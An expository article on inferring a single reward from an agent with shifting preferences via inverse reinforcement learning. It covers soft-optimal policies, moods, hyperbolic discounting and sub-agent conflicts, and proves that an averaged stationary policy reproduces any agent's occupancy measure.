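# Inferring one consistent reward from an agent whose preferences shift

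## Reading a reward from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring what an agent, whether a person, an animal or a machine, is pursuing from a record of its behaviour. An observer sees the situations the agent meets and the choices it makes, and looks for a reward function that would explain those choices. A reward function assigns a number to each action in each situation, and it explains the choices if an agent seeking a high total would have behaved in much the same way. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) gives the examples of an economist who watches workers choose between job offers and an engineer who watches expert drivers in traffic.

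Most methods assume that the agent wants the same thing throughout the observations, but people's wants often change. Somebody might work hard on some days and idle on others, with nothing in their circumstances to explain the difference. A single description of what this person pursues could still be useful to a friend, an employer or a program that plans their week, if it predicted what they usually do. But such a description may not exist, and if it does, it may not match anything the person actually wants.

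### The vocabulary of decision processes

Researchers usually model the agent's situation as a Markov decision process, in which what happens next depends only on the current situation and choice. Suppose a self-employed person wakes each morning in one of two *states*, rested or tired. In each state, they can take one of two *actions*, working or idling. The *transitions* give the probability of each next state after each action. Here, working always leads to a tired morning and idling always leads to a rested one. The *reward* is 4 for working when rested, 0 for working when tired, and 1 for idling in either state.

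A *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state. For example, a policy might be to work with probability 0.9 when rested and never when tired. This policy is *stationary* because it depends only on the current state, not on the date or past events. The *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward's value for each step of delay. With γ = 0.5, a reward of 4 tomorrow is worth 2 today.

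The *value* of a state $s$ under a policy π is the discounted total that the agent can expect from there on:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t}\, r(s_t, a_t) \,\middle|\, s_0 = s\right]$$

The *Q-value* of an action is the same kind of total for an agent that takes this action first and follows the policy afterwards. With $T(s'|s,a)$ for the transition probabilities,

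$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s'|s,a)\, V^{\pi}(s')$$

An *optimal policy* has the highest value that any policy can reach, in every state at once. In the example, with γ = 0.5, the optimal policy is to work when rested and idle when tired. A rested morning is then worth 6 and a tired one 4, and the Q-values follow:

| Morning | Action | Reward today | Next morning | Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
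| Rested | Work | 4 | Tired | 4 + 0.5 × 4 = 6 |
| Rested | Idle | 1 | Rested | 1 + 0.5 × 6 = 4 |
| Tired | Work | 0 | Tired | 0 + 0.5 × 4 = 2 |
| Tired | Idle | 1 | Rested | 1 + 0.5 × 6 = 4 |

This person works on some days and idles on others, but one reward, together with the state they wake up in, explains the whole pattern. So alternation by itself is no sign that preferences have shifted. The observer first has to check whether something in the situation explains it.

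### Optimal and soft-optimal policies

Real records are less consistent than this. An optimal policy typically picks a single action in each state, so one idle morning after a good night's sleep would refute the model. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of the economic and machine-learning literature, describe this as a problem of statistical degeneracy, in which different people in the same observed state make different choices and the model cannot explain why. A second drawback, which Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) point out in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, is that the optimal choice does not vary smoothly with the reward. Slightly raising the reward for idling has no effect on the choice until the reward reaches some threshold, where the choice switches entirely.

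The usual remedy is to give the agent a bonus for randomness. The measure of randomness is entropy, $H(\pi(\cdot|s)) = -\sum_a \pi(a|s)\log \pi(a|s)$, which is zero when one action is certain and greatest when all actions are equally likely. The *soft-optimal policy* is the one that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t}\Big(r(s_t,a_t) + \lambda H(\pi(\cdot|s_t))\Big)\right]$$

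where λ, the temperature, sets the size of the bonus. To find this policy, take one state at a time. The agent has to choose probabilities $q_a$ that maximise $\sum_a q_a Q(s,a) + \lambda H(q)$, where the Q-values now include the entropy bonuses still to come. Setting the derivative to zero, subject to the probabilities adding up to one, makes $\log q_a$ equal to $Q(s,a)/\lambda$ plus a constant that is the same for every action. Exponentiating and rescaling gives the softmax formula:

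$$\pi(a|s) = \frac{\exp\big(Q(s,a)/\lambda\big)}{\sum_{a'} \exp\big(Q(s,a')/\lambda\big)}$$

Better actions are more likely, and no action has probability zero. In the example, the better action is worth 2 more than the other in each state, and the entropy bonus happens to leave that difference unchanged with the numbers chosen. The person therefore works on about 88% of rested mornings when λ = 1, 98% when λ = 0.5, and 55% when λ = 10. As λ falls towards zero, the policy approaches the optimal one.

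For anyone who wants to infer a reward, the useful feature of the formula is that frequencies now carry information about strength. Dividing the probability of one action by that of another and taking logarithms gives

$$\lambda \log \frac{\pi(a|s)}{\pi(a'|s)} = Q(s,a) - Q(s,a')$$

An observer who sees the agent work on 88 of 100 mornings when it is rested, and assumes λ is 1, can conclude that working is worth about 2 more than idling. Under the strictly optimal model, the observer could learn only which action was better, not by how much.

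The randomness in the agent's behaviour can be interpreted in different ways. Machine-learning researchers write it into the agent's objective, as above. Economists, who call the same inference problem dynamic discrete choice, assume instead that the agent always takes the best action given small private influences, such as a headache or a phone call, that the observer cannot see. Kang proves that the two accounts give the same policy when these influences follow a Gumbel distribution, which is roughly bell-shaped, with matching scale and an average of zero. An observer then cannot use any record of states and actions to distinguish the two accounts, even though they describe different processes inside the agent. This ambiguity is mild here, but it matters a good deal for agents with shifting preferences.

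### Inverting a behavioural model

A *behavioural model* is a rule that takes a reward function and returns a policy. Two examples are "the agent follows the optimal policy" and "the agent follows the soft-optimal policy with λ = 1". *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) defines inverse reinforcement learning as inferring a reward from a policy by inverting a behavioural model. An observer who assumes a different model will therefore infer a different reward from the same behaviour.

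Skalse and Abate describe Boltzmann rationality, one of the most common models, in which the probability of an action is proportional to $\exp(\beta Q^*(s,a))$. It resembles the soft-optimal model, with β corresponding to 1/λ, but $Q^*$ is the ordinary optimal Q-value, without an entropy bonus. Rawat and Rust interpret the randomness as error in the Boltzmann-rational agent and as intention in the soft-optimal one. The Boltzmann-rational agent plans as though it will make no mistakes, whereas the soft-optimal agent accounts for its own future randomness.

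In practice the observer rarely has the policy, only a record of states and actions. If the agent follows one stationary policy and returns to every state often enough, the observer can estimate that policy by counting. For example, the share of rested mornings on which the person works converges to the probability of working when rested. Many algorithms skip this step and fit the reward to the record directly. The maximum-entropy method that Rawat and Rust describe starts from a reward that is a weighted sum of known features, such as hours worked and hours of rest, and repeats three steps until the predicted and recorded totals for each feature agree. It computes the soft-optimal policy for the current weights. It then predicts how much of each feature an agent with that policy would accumulate. Finally, it moves the weights in the direction of the gap between the recorded and predicted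 totals, so if the person worked more than predicted, the weight on work goes up. Ziebart and colleagues applied a method of this family to the routes of taxi drivers in Pittsburgh and, by Rawat and Rust's account, correctly predicted nearly 80% of the trips kept aside for testing.

Cao and colleagues trace the problem of inferring a reward from behaviour to Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether one could recover the coefficients of a cost function by watching a controller that minimises it, and to economists who tried in the 1970s to infer utility functions from choices. Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, posed the problem for machine learning. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, gave the first well-known algorithms, two for an observer who knows the whole policy and one for an observer with only a finite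 set of trajectories. They also found that many different reward functions fit the same behaviour, which has remained a difficulty for the field.

### Imitation and preference elicitation

How much that difficulty matters depends on what the reward is for. Ng and Russell already considered both teaching a machine a skill by demonstration and finding out what reward a natural system is optimising. Skalse and Abate draw a sharper distinction between *imitation* and *preference elicitation*. In imitation, the learned reward need not match the agent's actual preferences as long as it helps produce the right behaviour, whereas preference elicitation aims to recover those preferences.

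In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) present an algorithm that produces a policy that performs nearly as well as the expert's under the expert's unknown reward, even though it may never recover that reward. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, any policy that matches the expert's expected discounted total of every feature earns the same expected total reward, whatever the weights. The learner can therefore match these totals without determining the weights.

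An imitator can copy an agent's policy directly, which is called behaviour cloning and requires no assumption that the agent is pursuing anything. The argument for inferring a reward instead is that a reward is compact and transfers better to new problems. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) notes that a learned reward remains a useful starting point when the new agent's problem differs mildly from the old one, for instance by containing extra states that a copied table of actions would not cover.

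Preference elicitation requires more than finding a reward that fits past behaviour. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines a game in which a human and a robot both receive the human's reward, but the robot does not know at the start what that reward is. A robot that settles on the wrong reward will pursue the wrong thing on the human's behalf, even if that reward fits everything the human has done so far.

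Economists often need the real preferences to predict how people would behave under a policy that hasn't been tried. Rawat and Rust describe a study of Danish car ownership by Gillingham and colleagues. Denmark has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, and the tax has varied so little that past behaviour alone could not show what a lower one would do. The researchers estimated car buyers' preferences under the existing tax, then computed how the same buyers would behave under other tax rates. A reward that reproduced purchases at the old rate would have helped only if it also correctly represented why people bought cars.

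### When one reward does not last

All of this assumes that there is one reward to find. In Kang's formal set-up, for example, every observation comes from a single expert policy. Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026) object in *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* that the traditional assumption of one unchanging reward excludes agents that switch goals partway through a task. An agent's priorities may also drift over months, or it may weigh the future differently as a deadline approaches.

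Suppose the self-employed person's mood affects whether they work, and the observer cannot see it. On two rested mornings out of three they wake up ambitious and work with probability 0.95. On the third they wake up indifferent and work with probability 0.2. Over a long record they work on 70% of rested mornings, since (2 × 0.95 + 0.2)/3 = 0.7.

One response is *behaviour matching*, which looks for a single fixed reward whose soft-optimal policy reproduces the agent's behaviour on average. This reward is not meant to describe the agent's moods. In the example, with λ = 1, it must favour working over idling on a rested morning by log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. Taken at face value, it describes someone with a mild, steady inclination to work. The person is not like that on any particular morning, but the reward reproduces how often they work in the long run.

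The other response, *component reconstruction*, aims to recover the components that together produce the agent's behaviour, and the rule by which the agent combines or alternates them. The components may be separate rewards, moods or discounting rules. Here a full answer would be an ambitious reward, an indifferent reward and the two-to-one odds between them. Sheng and colleagues have a similar aim. They train a small neural network to estimate, from what has happened so far, which of several intentions is active at each step, and they fit a separate reward to each intention. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lets the reward vary with time and narrows down the candidates partly by preferring those that rarely switch.

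The names "behaviour matching" and "component reconstruction" are not standard in the literature, and the two aims do not correspond exactly to imitation and preference elicitation. Behaviour matching aims to provide what an imitator usually needs, and component reconstruction is an ambitious form of elicitation. But an imitator who cares about the order of good and bad days, as well as their number, may also find the components useful.

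## Ways in which an agent's preferences can shift

An observer can see only what an agent chooses, so economists often define preferences in terms of choices. Someone who takes a job writing a report when they could have built a website has a *revealed preference* for writing the report. A set of choices is consistent if there is a fixed ranking of outcomes under which each choice is the best one available. The ranking can't contain ties, because if every outcome were tied, any set of choices would count as consistent.

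### Choices that no ranking explains

A toy agent from discussions of how machines might learn human values is inconsistent even though nothing about it ever changes. It has three rankings of the possible outcomes. If one option beats all the others on at least two of the rankings, the agent takes it. Otherwise it chooses at random. Suppose the self-employed person works this way, and ranks three possible jobs by pay, by interest and by ease:

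| Ranking | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | Report | Website | Article |
| Interest | Website | Article | Report |
| Ease | Article | Report | Website |

The person takes the report over the website because the report pays better and is easier. They take the website over the article because the website pays better and is more interesting. A fixed ranking would therefore have to put the report above the article, but the person takes the article over the report because the article is more interesting and easier. If all three jobs are available, the report pays best, the website is the most interesting and the article is the easiest, so none has a majority and the person picks at random.

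Noise around a fixed reward for each job can't produce this cycle. If the person chose by the softmax formula, the log-odds of taking one job over another would equal the difference between their rewards, divided by λ. These differences add up to zero around the cycle, so the log-odds must too. But a person who takes the preferred job in each pair more than half the time has three positive log-odds, which can't add up to zero.

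A reward function can still fit this cycle because the state can include which jobs are on offer. A function that gives a reward of 1 for choosing the report over the website, the website over the article, and the article over the report makes all three choices optimal. This function predicts what the person will choose but gives almost no information about why.

### Moods, drift and learning

A soft-optimal agent with one reward has the same choice probabilities each time it returns to a state, regardless of the date or what it did on earlier visits. An observer could therefore shuffle the order of its choices in that state without losing information about the reward. If the order does matter, noise around one reward can't fully explain the agent's choices.

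An agent can alternate between several rewards, as in the mood example. *A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers an agent with several behavioural modes, each with its own reward. A single mode produces each whole trajectory, and the observer does not know which. The model of Sheng and colleagues, by contrast, allows switches partway through a trajectory. It also drops the assumption of some earlier models that the next intention depends only on the current one.

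How long a mood lasts affects whether an observer can distinguish it from noise. If the self-employed person's mood each morning is independent of the last, their choices on rested mornings look exactly like independent draws with a 70% chance of work, and one steady reward fits them perfectly. Suppose instead that each mood lasts for months, with the same two-to-one odds overall. The person still works on 70% of rested mornings, but working on one is now a sign of ambition, and they also work on the next one about 88% of the time. After a rested morning of idling, they work on the next one only about 28% of the time.

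The same 70% could come from slow drift in a single reward. The person might work on 90% of rested mornings at the start of the year and 50% by the end, as their interest in the work fades. Noise around a fixed reward would give roughly the same share in January as in December. *Identifying Latent Intentions via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that researchers have traditionally modelled an animal's reward as a weighted sum whose weights change smoothly over time, and have more recently proposed abrupt switches between intentions. A reward can change over time even if the agent's preferences don't. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* lists changes in the environment and in the task's requirements as other causes.

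An agent that is still learning can look as though its preferences are drifting when only its beliefs are. The standard model is Q-learning, in which the agent keeps an estimate of each action's Q-value and corrects it after each step:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\Big[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\Big]$$

The bracketed term is the gap between what the agent has just experienced and what it expected, and α sets how far one experience moves the estimate. Suppose the person initially believes that working is as rewarding on tired mornings as on rested ones. They work when tired at first, find that it gives them no reward, and gradually stop. An observer who fitted a drifting reward would infer a growing dislike of working when tired, although the reward for it was always 0.

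Unlike drift or noise, learning follows the outcomes the agent has experienced, and it tapers off once they stop surprising the agent. This pattern can be hard to see in real data. *Identifying Latent Intentions* studies repeated public good games, in which players decide how much money to put into a shared pot that benefits everyone. According to the paper, it is a long-standing question whether Q-learning adequately describes how people play these games. The paper offers switching between intentions as an alternative explanation for some players' behavior.

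### Discounting that reverses plans

An agent can also have one unchanging reward, know everything about its situation, and still abandon its own plans. Lattimore and Hutter (2011) give a common example in *Time Consistent Discounting*: many people prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but 30 days later they would rather have $100 immediately than $110 the next day. The sums and dates are the same, and only the time left until the payments has changed.

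LessWrong Wiki's *Dynamic inconsistency* defines dynamic inconsistency as a disagreement between an earlier and a later self about what the later self should do. For example, someone decides on Tuesday that if they buy whisky the next day, they should not drink it before the weekend, however tempted they are. On Wednesday they buy it and drink it. Someone who doesn't want to swim on Tuesday but swims on Wednesday is not inconsistent in this sense, because Tuesday's preference was only about Tuesday. A person whose moods change may therefore never be dynamically inconsistent.

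The usual explanation is *hyperbolic discounting*, in which a reward $t$ steps away has weight $1/(1+kt)$, with $k > 0$. In Skalse and Abate's example, $k = 1$, so rewards now, one step away and two steps away have weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/3. A person can buy a gym membership (reward −1) or go home (0). A member can exercise (−16) or go home (0). After exercising, the member enjoys the benefits (30), and the episode ends.

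At the start, the plan to buy a membership, exercise and enjoy the benefits is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1. Once the person is a member, every remaining reward is one step closer, so exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1.

| Plan | Value at the start | Value of the rest of the plan, once a member |
|---|---|---|
| Buy, exercise, enjoy | 1 | −1 |
| Buy, then go home | −1 | 0 |
| Go home at once | 0 | (never becomes a member) |

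The best plan at the start therefore includes a step that the person will not want to take when the time comes. Skalse and Abate distinguish three kinds of policy for an agent in this position:

- A *resolute* agent keeps to the plan that was best at the start. It buys the membership and exercises.
- A *naive* agent makes the best plan afresh at every step and assumes it will carry that plan out. It buys the membership, then goes home.
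- A *sophisticated* agent predicts its own later choices and does the best it can given them. It foresees that it would not exercise, so it goes home without buying.

*Time-consistent stopping under decreasing impatience* (2015) traces these ideas to the economist Robert Strotz, who proposed in 1955 that a person with such preferences should either commit in advance or look for a plan that none of their future selves would want to abandon.

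Strotz also showed that only exponential discounting, with weights $1, \gamma, \gamma^2, \ldots$, avoids such reversals altogether. In the gym example, exercising gives a reward of −16 and then 30 one step later, so it is worthwhile only if the later reward's weight is more than 16/30, or about 0.53, of the earlier one's. That ratio is (1/3)/(1/2), or 0.67, when viewed from the start, but (1/2)/1, or 0.5, for a member, so the ranking reverses. To rule out reversals for rewards of every size, the ratio between one step's weight and the next must be the same at every distance, which is true only of exponential weights. An exponential discounter with γ above about 0.59 buys a membership and exercises, and one with a lower γ goes home at once, so no value of γ makes it optimal to buy a membership and not use it.

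For any other weighting, *Equilibrium policies when preferences are time inconsistent* (2008) describes many temporarily optimal policies, each best from one moment but not afterwards. Lattimore and Hutter imagine an agent that always cares equally about the present step and the next one, and about nothing later. It can collect a prize that grows slightly with each step it waits. At every step it plans to collect the prize on the next one, so it waits forever and gets nothing. They also prove that weights very close to consistent ones, such as exponential weights with rounding errors, can cause only a small loss.

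Strotz assumes that weights depend only on delay. Lattimore and Hutter also allow them to change with the agent's age, and prove that the agent then keeps to its plans if and only if each later set of weights is a multiple of the original weights for the dates that remain. For example, an agent that cares equally about every reward up to a fixed date satisfies this condition.

Some agents that appear to discount hyperbolically might have consistent preferences. *Microfoundations of Discounting* (2019) reports that behavioural economists tend to treat non-exponential discounting as a cognitive bias. But *Exploring Intrapersonal Game Theory* (2026), a post first published on the forum LessWrong, cites 1998 work by Sozou showing that hyperbolic weights are rational for an agent that discounts only because it might die and doesn't know how high the risk is. The longer this agent survives, the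 lower it judges the risk to be. If its weights at the start are 1, 1/2 and 1/3, then one step later it gives a reward one step ahead a weight of 2/3, not 1/2. Exercising is now worth −16 + 20 = 4, so this agent uses its membership. A single set of answers about present and future money would not distinguish it from the agent that stays at home.

Time-inconsistent discounting is easy to mistake for a different reward. Noise would lead some members to exercise and others not to, but the naive agent goes home every time. An observer who assumes exponential discounting could explain this by supposing that the agent likes buying memberships. Offering a commitment is a better test. The sophisticated agent would pay up to 1 at the start for a contract that forced it to exercise, because the contract raises the value of its best plan from 0 to 1. A soft-optimal agent with one reward would never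 pay to lose an option, because losing any option lowers its value. The test would miss the naive agent, which expects to exercise without a contract.

An agent can also undermine its own plans without any reversal of preference. *Agents Can Get Stuck in Self-distrusting Equilibria*, another LessWrong post, describes Dean, who wants to work hard but stays up late because he doesn't believe he would work the next day even if he slept well. The post constructs an exponential discounter with the same problem. This agent makes the best choice at each step given its correct predictions of what it will do later, but it still does poorly overall. An observer could easily conclude that Dean enjoys staying up late. *Exploring Intrapersonal Game Theory* adds that discounting poorly explains procrastination and drug abuse when people don't enjoy them even at the time.

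### Two systems with different horizons

Impatience may also come from a conflict between two parts of a person, one of which looks much further ahead. A comment on the LessWrong post *Towards Sub-agent Dynamics and Conflict* describes someone who gets drunk at a party and feels terrible and unproductive the next morning. This person has a short-sighted motive to have fun and a far-sighted motive to get things done.

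Two such systems can each be consistent while the person's choices are inconsistent. Suppose the systems share the same reward, one discounts with γ = 0.9 and the other with γ = 0.1, and the person acts on the average of their valuations. A reward then has a weight of (0.9 + 0.1)/2 = 0.5 if it is one step away and (0.81 + 0.01)/2 = 0.41 if it is two steps away. The first step of delay halves the weight, but the second reduces it by only 18%. The person therefore prefers a reward of 1.5 in two steps, valued at 0.615, to a reward of 1 in one step, valued at 0.5. One step later, the smaller reward is immediate and they choose it, because they value it at 1 and the larger one at 0.75. An observer who sees only these choices cannot distinguish the person from a single agent with the averaged weights.

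If the two systems take turns instead, the behaviour resembles alternating moods, except that only the patience changes and the reward stays the same. The commenter expects this conflict to be unstable. On the morning after the party, the far-sighted motive gives the person a reason to commit to not drinking again, and the short-sighted motive gives them no reason to resist that commitment because its effects lie too far in the future. Over time the person should therefore become more patient, which an observer might take for drift. The commenter concedes that many people keep partying for years, and guesses that social cues and advertising keep renewing the short-sighted motive.

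### What the choice probabilities depend on

The first section described how an observer can estimate a stationary policy by counting. Some inconsistent agents have a stationary policy too, so an observer can treat their records in the same way. For others, the probability of an action depends on something besides the current state:

| Agent | What its choices depend on, besides the state |
|---|---|
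| Three rankings and a majority rule | Nothing, if the state includes the options on offer |
| Moods, independent at each step | Nothing, once the observer averages over moods |
| Moods that last | The current mood |
| Drifting reward | The date |
| Learner | The outcomes so far |
| Naive or sophisticated discounter | Nothing is needed, in an episodic problem |
| Resolute discounter | Often the time since the start |
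| Two systems that take turns | Which system is in control |

A problem is *episodic* if it always ends within some fixed number of steps. Skalse and Abate prove that every episodic problem has at least one stationary naive policy and at least one stationary sophisticated policy, whatever the discounting. Naive and sophisticated agents both measure delay from the present, so returning to a state puts them in the same position as before.

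A resolute agent discounts all rewards from the start of the episode, so it may act differently in the same state at different times. Suppose the gym gives some people a free membership at the start of the episode. A resolute person who gets one values exercising at −1 and goes home. A resolute person who bought a membership one step earlier values the remaining rewards at −16/2 + 30/3 = 2 and exercises. No stationary policy describes both people, because they act differently in the same state. Skalse and Abate prove more generally that some episodic problems have no stationary resolute policy.

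The noisy versions of the naive and sophisticated agents, which apply the softmax formula to each agent's own Q-values, are also stationary. With β = 1, and counting only the two actions available in each state, the noisy naive agent buys a membership 73% of the time and the noisy sophisticated agent 27% of the time. As members, both exercise 27% of the time. An observer who counted the agents' choices could recover these percentages but would not learn that either agent's preferences reverse.

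Averaging needs care even among stationary policies. Skalse and Abate show that an agent can have two sophisticated policies whose half-and-half mixture is not sophisticated, so the average of two sensible ways of behaving may be one that the agent would reject.

When a person's moods last, their past actions matter because they are evidence about the current mood, which the observer can't see. If the observer could add the mood to the state, the person's policy would be stationary again. The same is true when preferences depend on the date or on a learner's current estimates.

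### Inconsistency as protection

Inconsistency might have a use, although the discussion so far treats it as a defect or a nuisance. *Towards Sub-agent Dynamics and Conflict* restates a hypothesis from its author's previous post that inconsistent preferences may emerge because they protect an agent from gaming its own internal measures of success. An agent cannot observe its success directly. It can observe only internal signs, such as feeling successful, and may be able to improve those signs without achieving anything.

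In one example, Alice wants to be successful. She avoids applying to a prestigious university because a rejection would make her feel less successful, and applies to a worse one that is sure to accept her. If she also wants a friend to see her as successful, she feels guilty about not applying, because it might look like cowardice to the friend, and she applies after all. In the simplest version of the model, each set of preferences has a probability, and each of Alice's actions serves one set drawn at random. This makes her less consistent but hedges against her favourite measure of success being a bad one.

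The hypothesis is speculative, and its author says it still needs to be put into mathematical form. One commenter objected that most people often fool themselves in this way, and that when they don't, it is because they care about doing the real thing. The author agreed that such self-deception is common, but said the puzzle is why people don't take it to a fatal extreme. The author had also claimed in the post that preferences never change in active inference, a theory in which agents act to bring about the observations they expect. Another commenter pointed out that versions with several layers fix only the deepest preferences, such as those for a safe body temperature, and the author accepted the correction. A more basic objection, from a separate discussion, is that several agents are a poor model of a single human mind.

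*Towards Sub-agent Dynamics and Conflict* itself casts doubt on the idea that an agent switches between preferences at random. In its example, Bob is a vegan who also wants to be a good family member. The first preference affects his shopping every day, and the second matters mostly when he visits his family. The two conflict when his family cooks him chicken for Christmas dinner. Whichever preference he acts on, Bob feels guilty about neglecting the other and may make up for it later, perhaps by donating to an animal charity if he ate the chicken. If so, acting on one preference would make him more likely to act on the other next, whereas the lasting moods described above make similar choices follow each other.

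The LessWrong post *Why Not Subagents?* gives a reason to expect conflicting preferences to disappear. Two people, John and David, share a pizza and swap it for another only if both prefer the new one. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but John likes anchovy least and David likes it most, so they never swap mushroom for anchovy or anchovy for pepperoni. The post argues that they could do better with a contract in which John gives up his veto on moving from mushroom to anchovy with some probability, and David gives up his on moving from anchovy to pepperoni with some other probability. If they choose the probabilities so that they end up with anchovy as often as before, the only overall change is less mushroom and more pepperoni, which both prefer. The post concludes that parts with conflicting preferences have an incentive to make such contracts until together they act like an agent with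 a single utility function.

The argument may not apply to every kind of inconsistency. According to the post, the contract may fail if the parties disagree about which swaps will come up, and its simple version assumes that they consider the future when they sign but not when they swap. Moods pose a further difficulty because a person is never in an ambitious mood and an indifferent one at the same time, so there is no moment when both sides could agree to a contract. The person would have to make a commitment in one mood that still held in the other, such as a deposit that they lose if they don't turn up for work.

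## What counts as the agent's typical behaviour

An agent whose preferences shift may have no fixed probability of working on a given morning, but it usually has an average frequency of being in each state and of taking each action there. An observer can treat these frequencies as the behaviour to match. Under fairly mild conditions, a single stationary policy produces exactly the same frequencies, and the observer can compute that policy from a record of the agent's behaviour without knowing anything about its moods.

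### A student with two moods

Suppose a student wakes up at home each morning and either stays there, which ends the day, or goes to the library. At the library they either work or browse, and then the day ends. Each day they are in a diligent or an idle mood, at random and with equal probability. The mood lasts all day, and the observer can't see it.

| Mood | Goes to the library | Works, once there | Goes and works |
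|---|---|---|---|
| Diligent | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| Idle | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.06 |

The student goes to the library on 60% of days, the average of 0.9 and 0.3, and works on 43.5% of days, the average of 0.81 and 0.06. The student's averaged policy is therefore to go to the library with probability 0.6 and, once there, to work with probability 0.435/0.6 = 0.725.

The student goes to the library three times as often on diligent days as on idle ones, so diligent days account for three quarters of the visits, and the second number is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.725. The plain average of 0.9 and 0.2, which is 0.55, is too low because it gives the two moods equal weight. A student who went with probability 0.6 and then worked with probability 0.55 would work on only 33% of days.

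The plain average would be correct if the student's mood changed at random on arrival, with even odds each time. *Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning with Mixture Policies* (Baram, Tennenholtz and Mannor, 2021) distinguishes these two cases. In an episodic mixture, the agent picks one component at the start of an episode and keeps it to the end. In a step mixture, it picks a new one after every step or every few steps. With the same two moods and the same odds, the student works on 43.5% of days in one case and 33% in the other, depending on when the mood changes.

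### The occupancy measure

The general way to record such frequencies is the *occupancy measure*. For a state $s$ and an action $a$, it is the expected number of times that the agent is in $s$ and takes $a$, with a visit at step $t$ multiplied by $\gamma^t$:

$$d(s,a) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t} \Pr(s_t = s,\ a_t = a)$$

Each of the student's days ends after at most two decisions, so discounting isn't needed and γ can be 1. The four entries are then 0.4 for staying at home, 0.6 for going to the library, 0.435 for working there and 0.165 for browsing there.

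An observer can calculate the agent's expected total reward under any reward function from the occupancy measure alone, by multiplying each entry by the reward for that state and action and adding up the results. Two agents with the same occupancy measure therefore earn the same expected total under every reward function.

The theorem behind behaviour matching applies to any policy at all, even one that depends on the whole history or on a hidden mood. Take its occupancy measure $d$ and define

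$$\bar\pi(a|s) = \frac{d(s,a)}{\sum_{a'} d(s,a')}$$

This stationary policy, called the averaged policy, has the same occupancy measure $d$. If the agent never visits a state, the formula gives 0/0 there, and any action probabilities can be used.

Hazan, Kakade and colleagues (2018), in *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration*, state the theorem for policies that may depend on the history, and credit it to Puterman's book on Markov decision processes. Syed, Bowling and Schapire (2008), in *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming*, prove a version for an agent that picks one of several stationary policies at random at the start and then sticks to it, much as the student does each morning. They needed this version because some algorithms that learn from an expert, including those of Abbeel and Ng, produce a random mixture of policies, and a single stationary policy is simpler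 to describe. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, add, citing Syed and colleagues, that no other stationary policy has the same occupancy measure. The averaged policy is therefore unique, except for arbitrary choices in states the agent never visits.

An agent with a hidden mood can be described by a rule that depends only on the history, even though the mood isn't in the history. *A property of sequential control processes* (Strauch and Veinott, 1966) shows that for any random choice at the start, such as a mood, some rule without that choice gives the whole process the same probabilities. The rule uses the history to calculate how likely each mood is, as an observer would. At the library, for example, it puts the chance of a diligent day at three quarters, and the agent works with probability 0.725.

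The theorem has been more useful to planners than to observers because it lets planners ignore non-stationary policies. For example, *Denumerable Constrained Markov Decision Processes and Finite Approximations* shows that stationary policies are optimal in discounted problems with countably many states and constraints on behaviour, and computes them by linear programming.

### Why the theorem holds

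The proof starts from a rule of bookkeeping. Every visit to a state is either the start of an episode or an arrival from somewhere else. With $p_0(s)$ for the probability of starting in $s$, this gives the *flow equation*:

$$\sum_{a} d(s,a) = p_0(s) + \gamma \sum_{s',a'} d(s',a')\, T(s|s',a')$$

The left side counts visits to $s$, and the right side counts starts and arrivals. An arrival comes one step after the action that caused it, hence the factor γ. For the library, the equation means that the 0.6 visits equal the 0.6 departures from home.

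The flow equation holds for every policy, however complicated, because the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on why the agent chose that action.

By the definition of the averaged policy, $d(s,a)$ is $\bar\pi(a|s)$ times the number of visits to $s$. Replacing that number with the right side of the flow equation gives

$$d(s,a) = \bar\pi(a|s)\Big[p_0(s) + \gamma \sum_{s',a'} d(s',a')\, T(s|s',a')\Big]$$

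Now consider an agent that really does follow $\bar\pi$, and call its occupancy measure $e$. It obeys the same equation with $e$ in place of $d$, since it takes action $a$ on a share $\bar\pi(a|s)$ of its visits to $s$. It remains to show that the equation has only one solution. Subtracting one version from the other, and writing $\Delta$ for $d - e$, leaves

$$\Delta(s,a) = \gamma\, \bar\pi(a|s) \sum_{s',a'} \Delta(s',a')\, T(s|s',a')$$

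Taking absolute values and summing over all states and actions shows that the total of $|\Delta|$ is at most γ times itself, because the policy's probabilities sum to one in each state and the transition probabilities sum to one after each action. If γ is below 1, the total must be zero, so $d$ and $e$ are the same. Syed and colleagues reach the same conclusion by showing that the matrix of the equations is invertible.

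The last step relies on discounting, but a guaranteed ending can replace it. In the library example, the visits to home determine the visits to the library, and then the day is over. Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau (2025), in *Absorbing Markov Decision Processes*, recall the general result for problems in which the expected time to the end is finite whatever the agent does. In these problems, for every policy, some stationary policy has the same occupancy measure. With neither discounting nor a guaranteed ending, the theorem can fail. *Notes on equivalent stationary policies in Markov decision processes with total rewards* (1996) constructs examples in which a nonstationary policy has an occupancy measure that no stationary policy shares.

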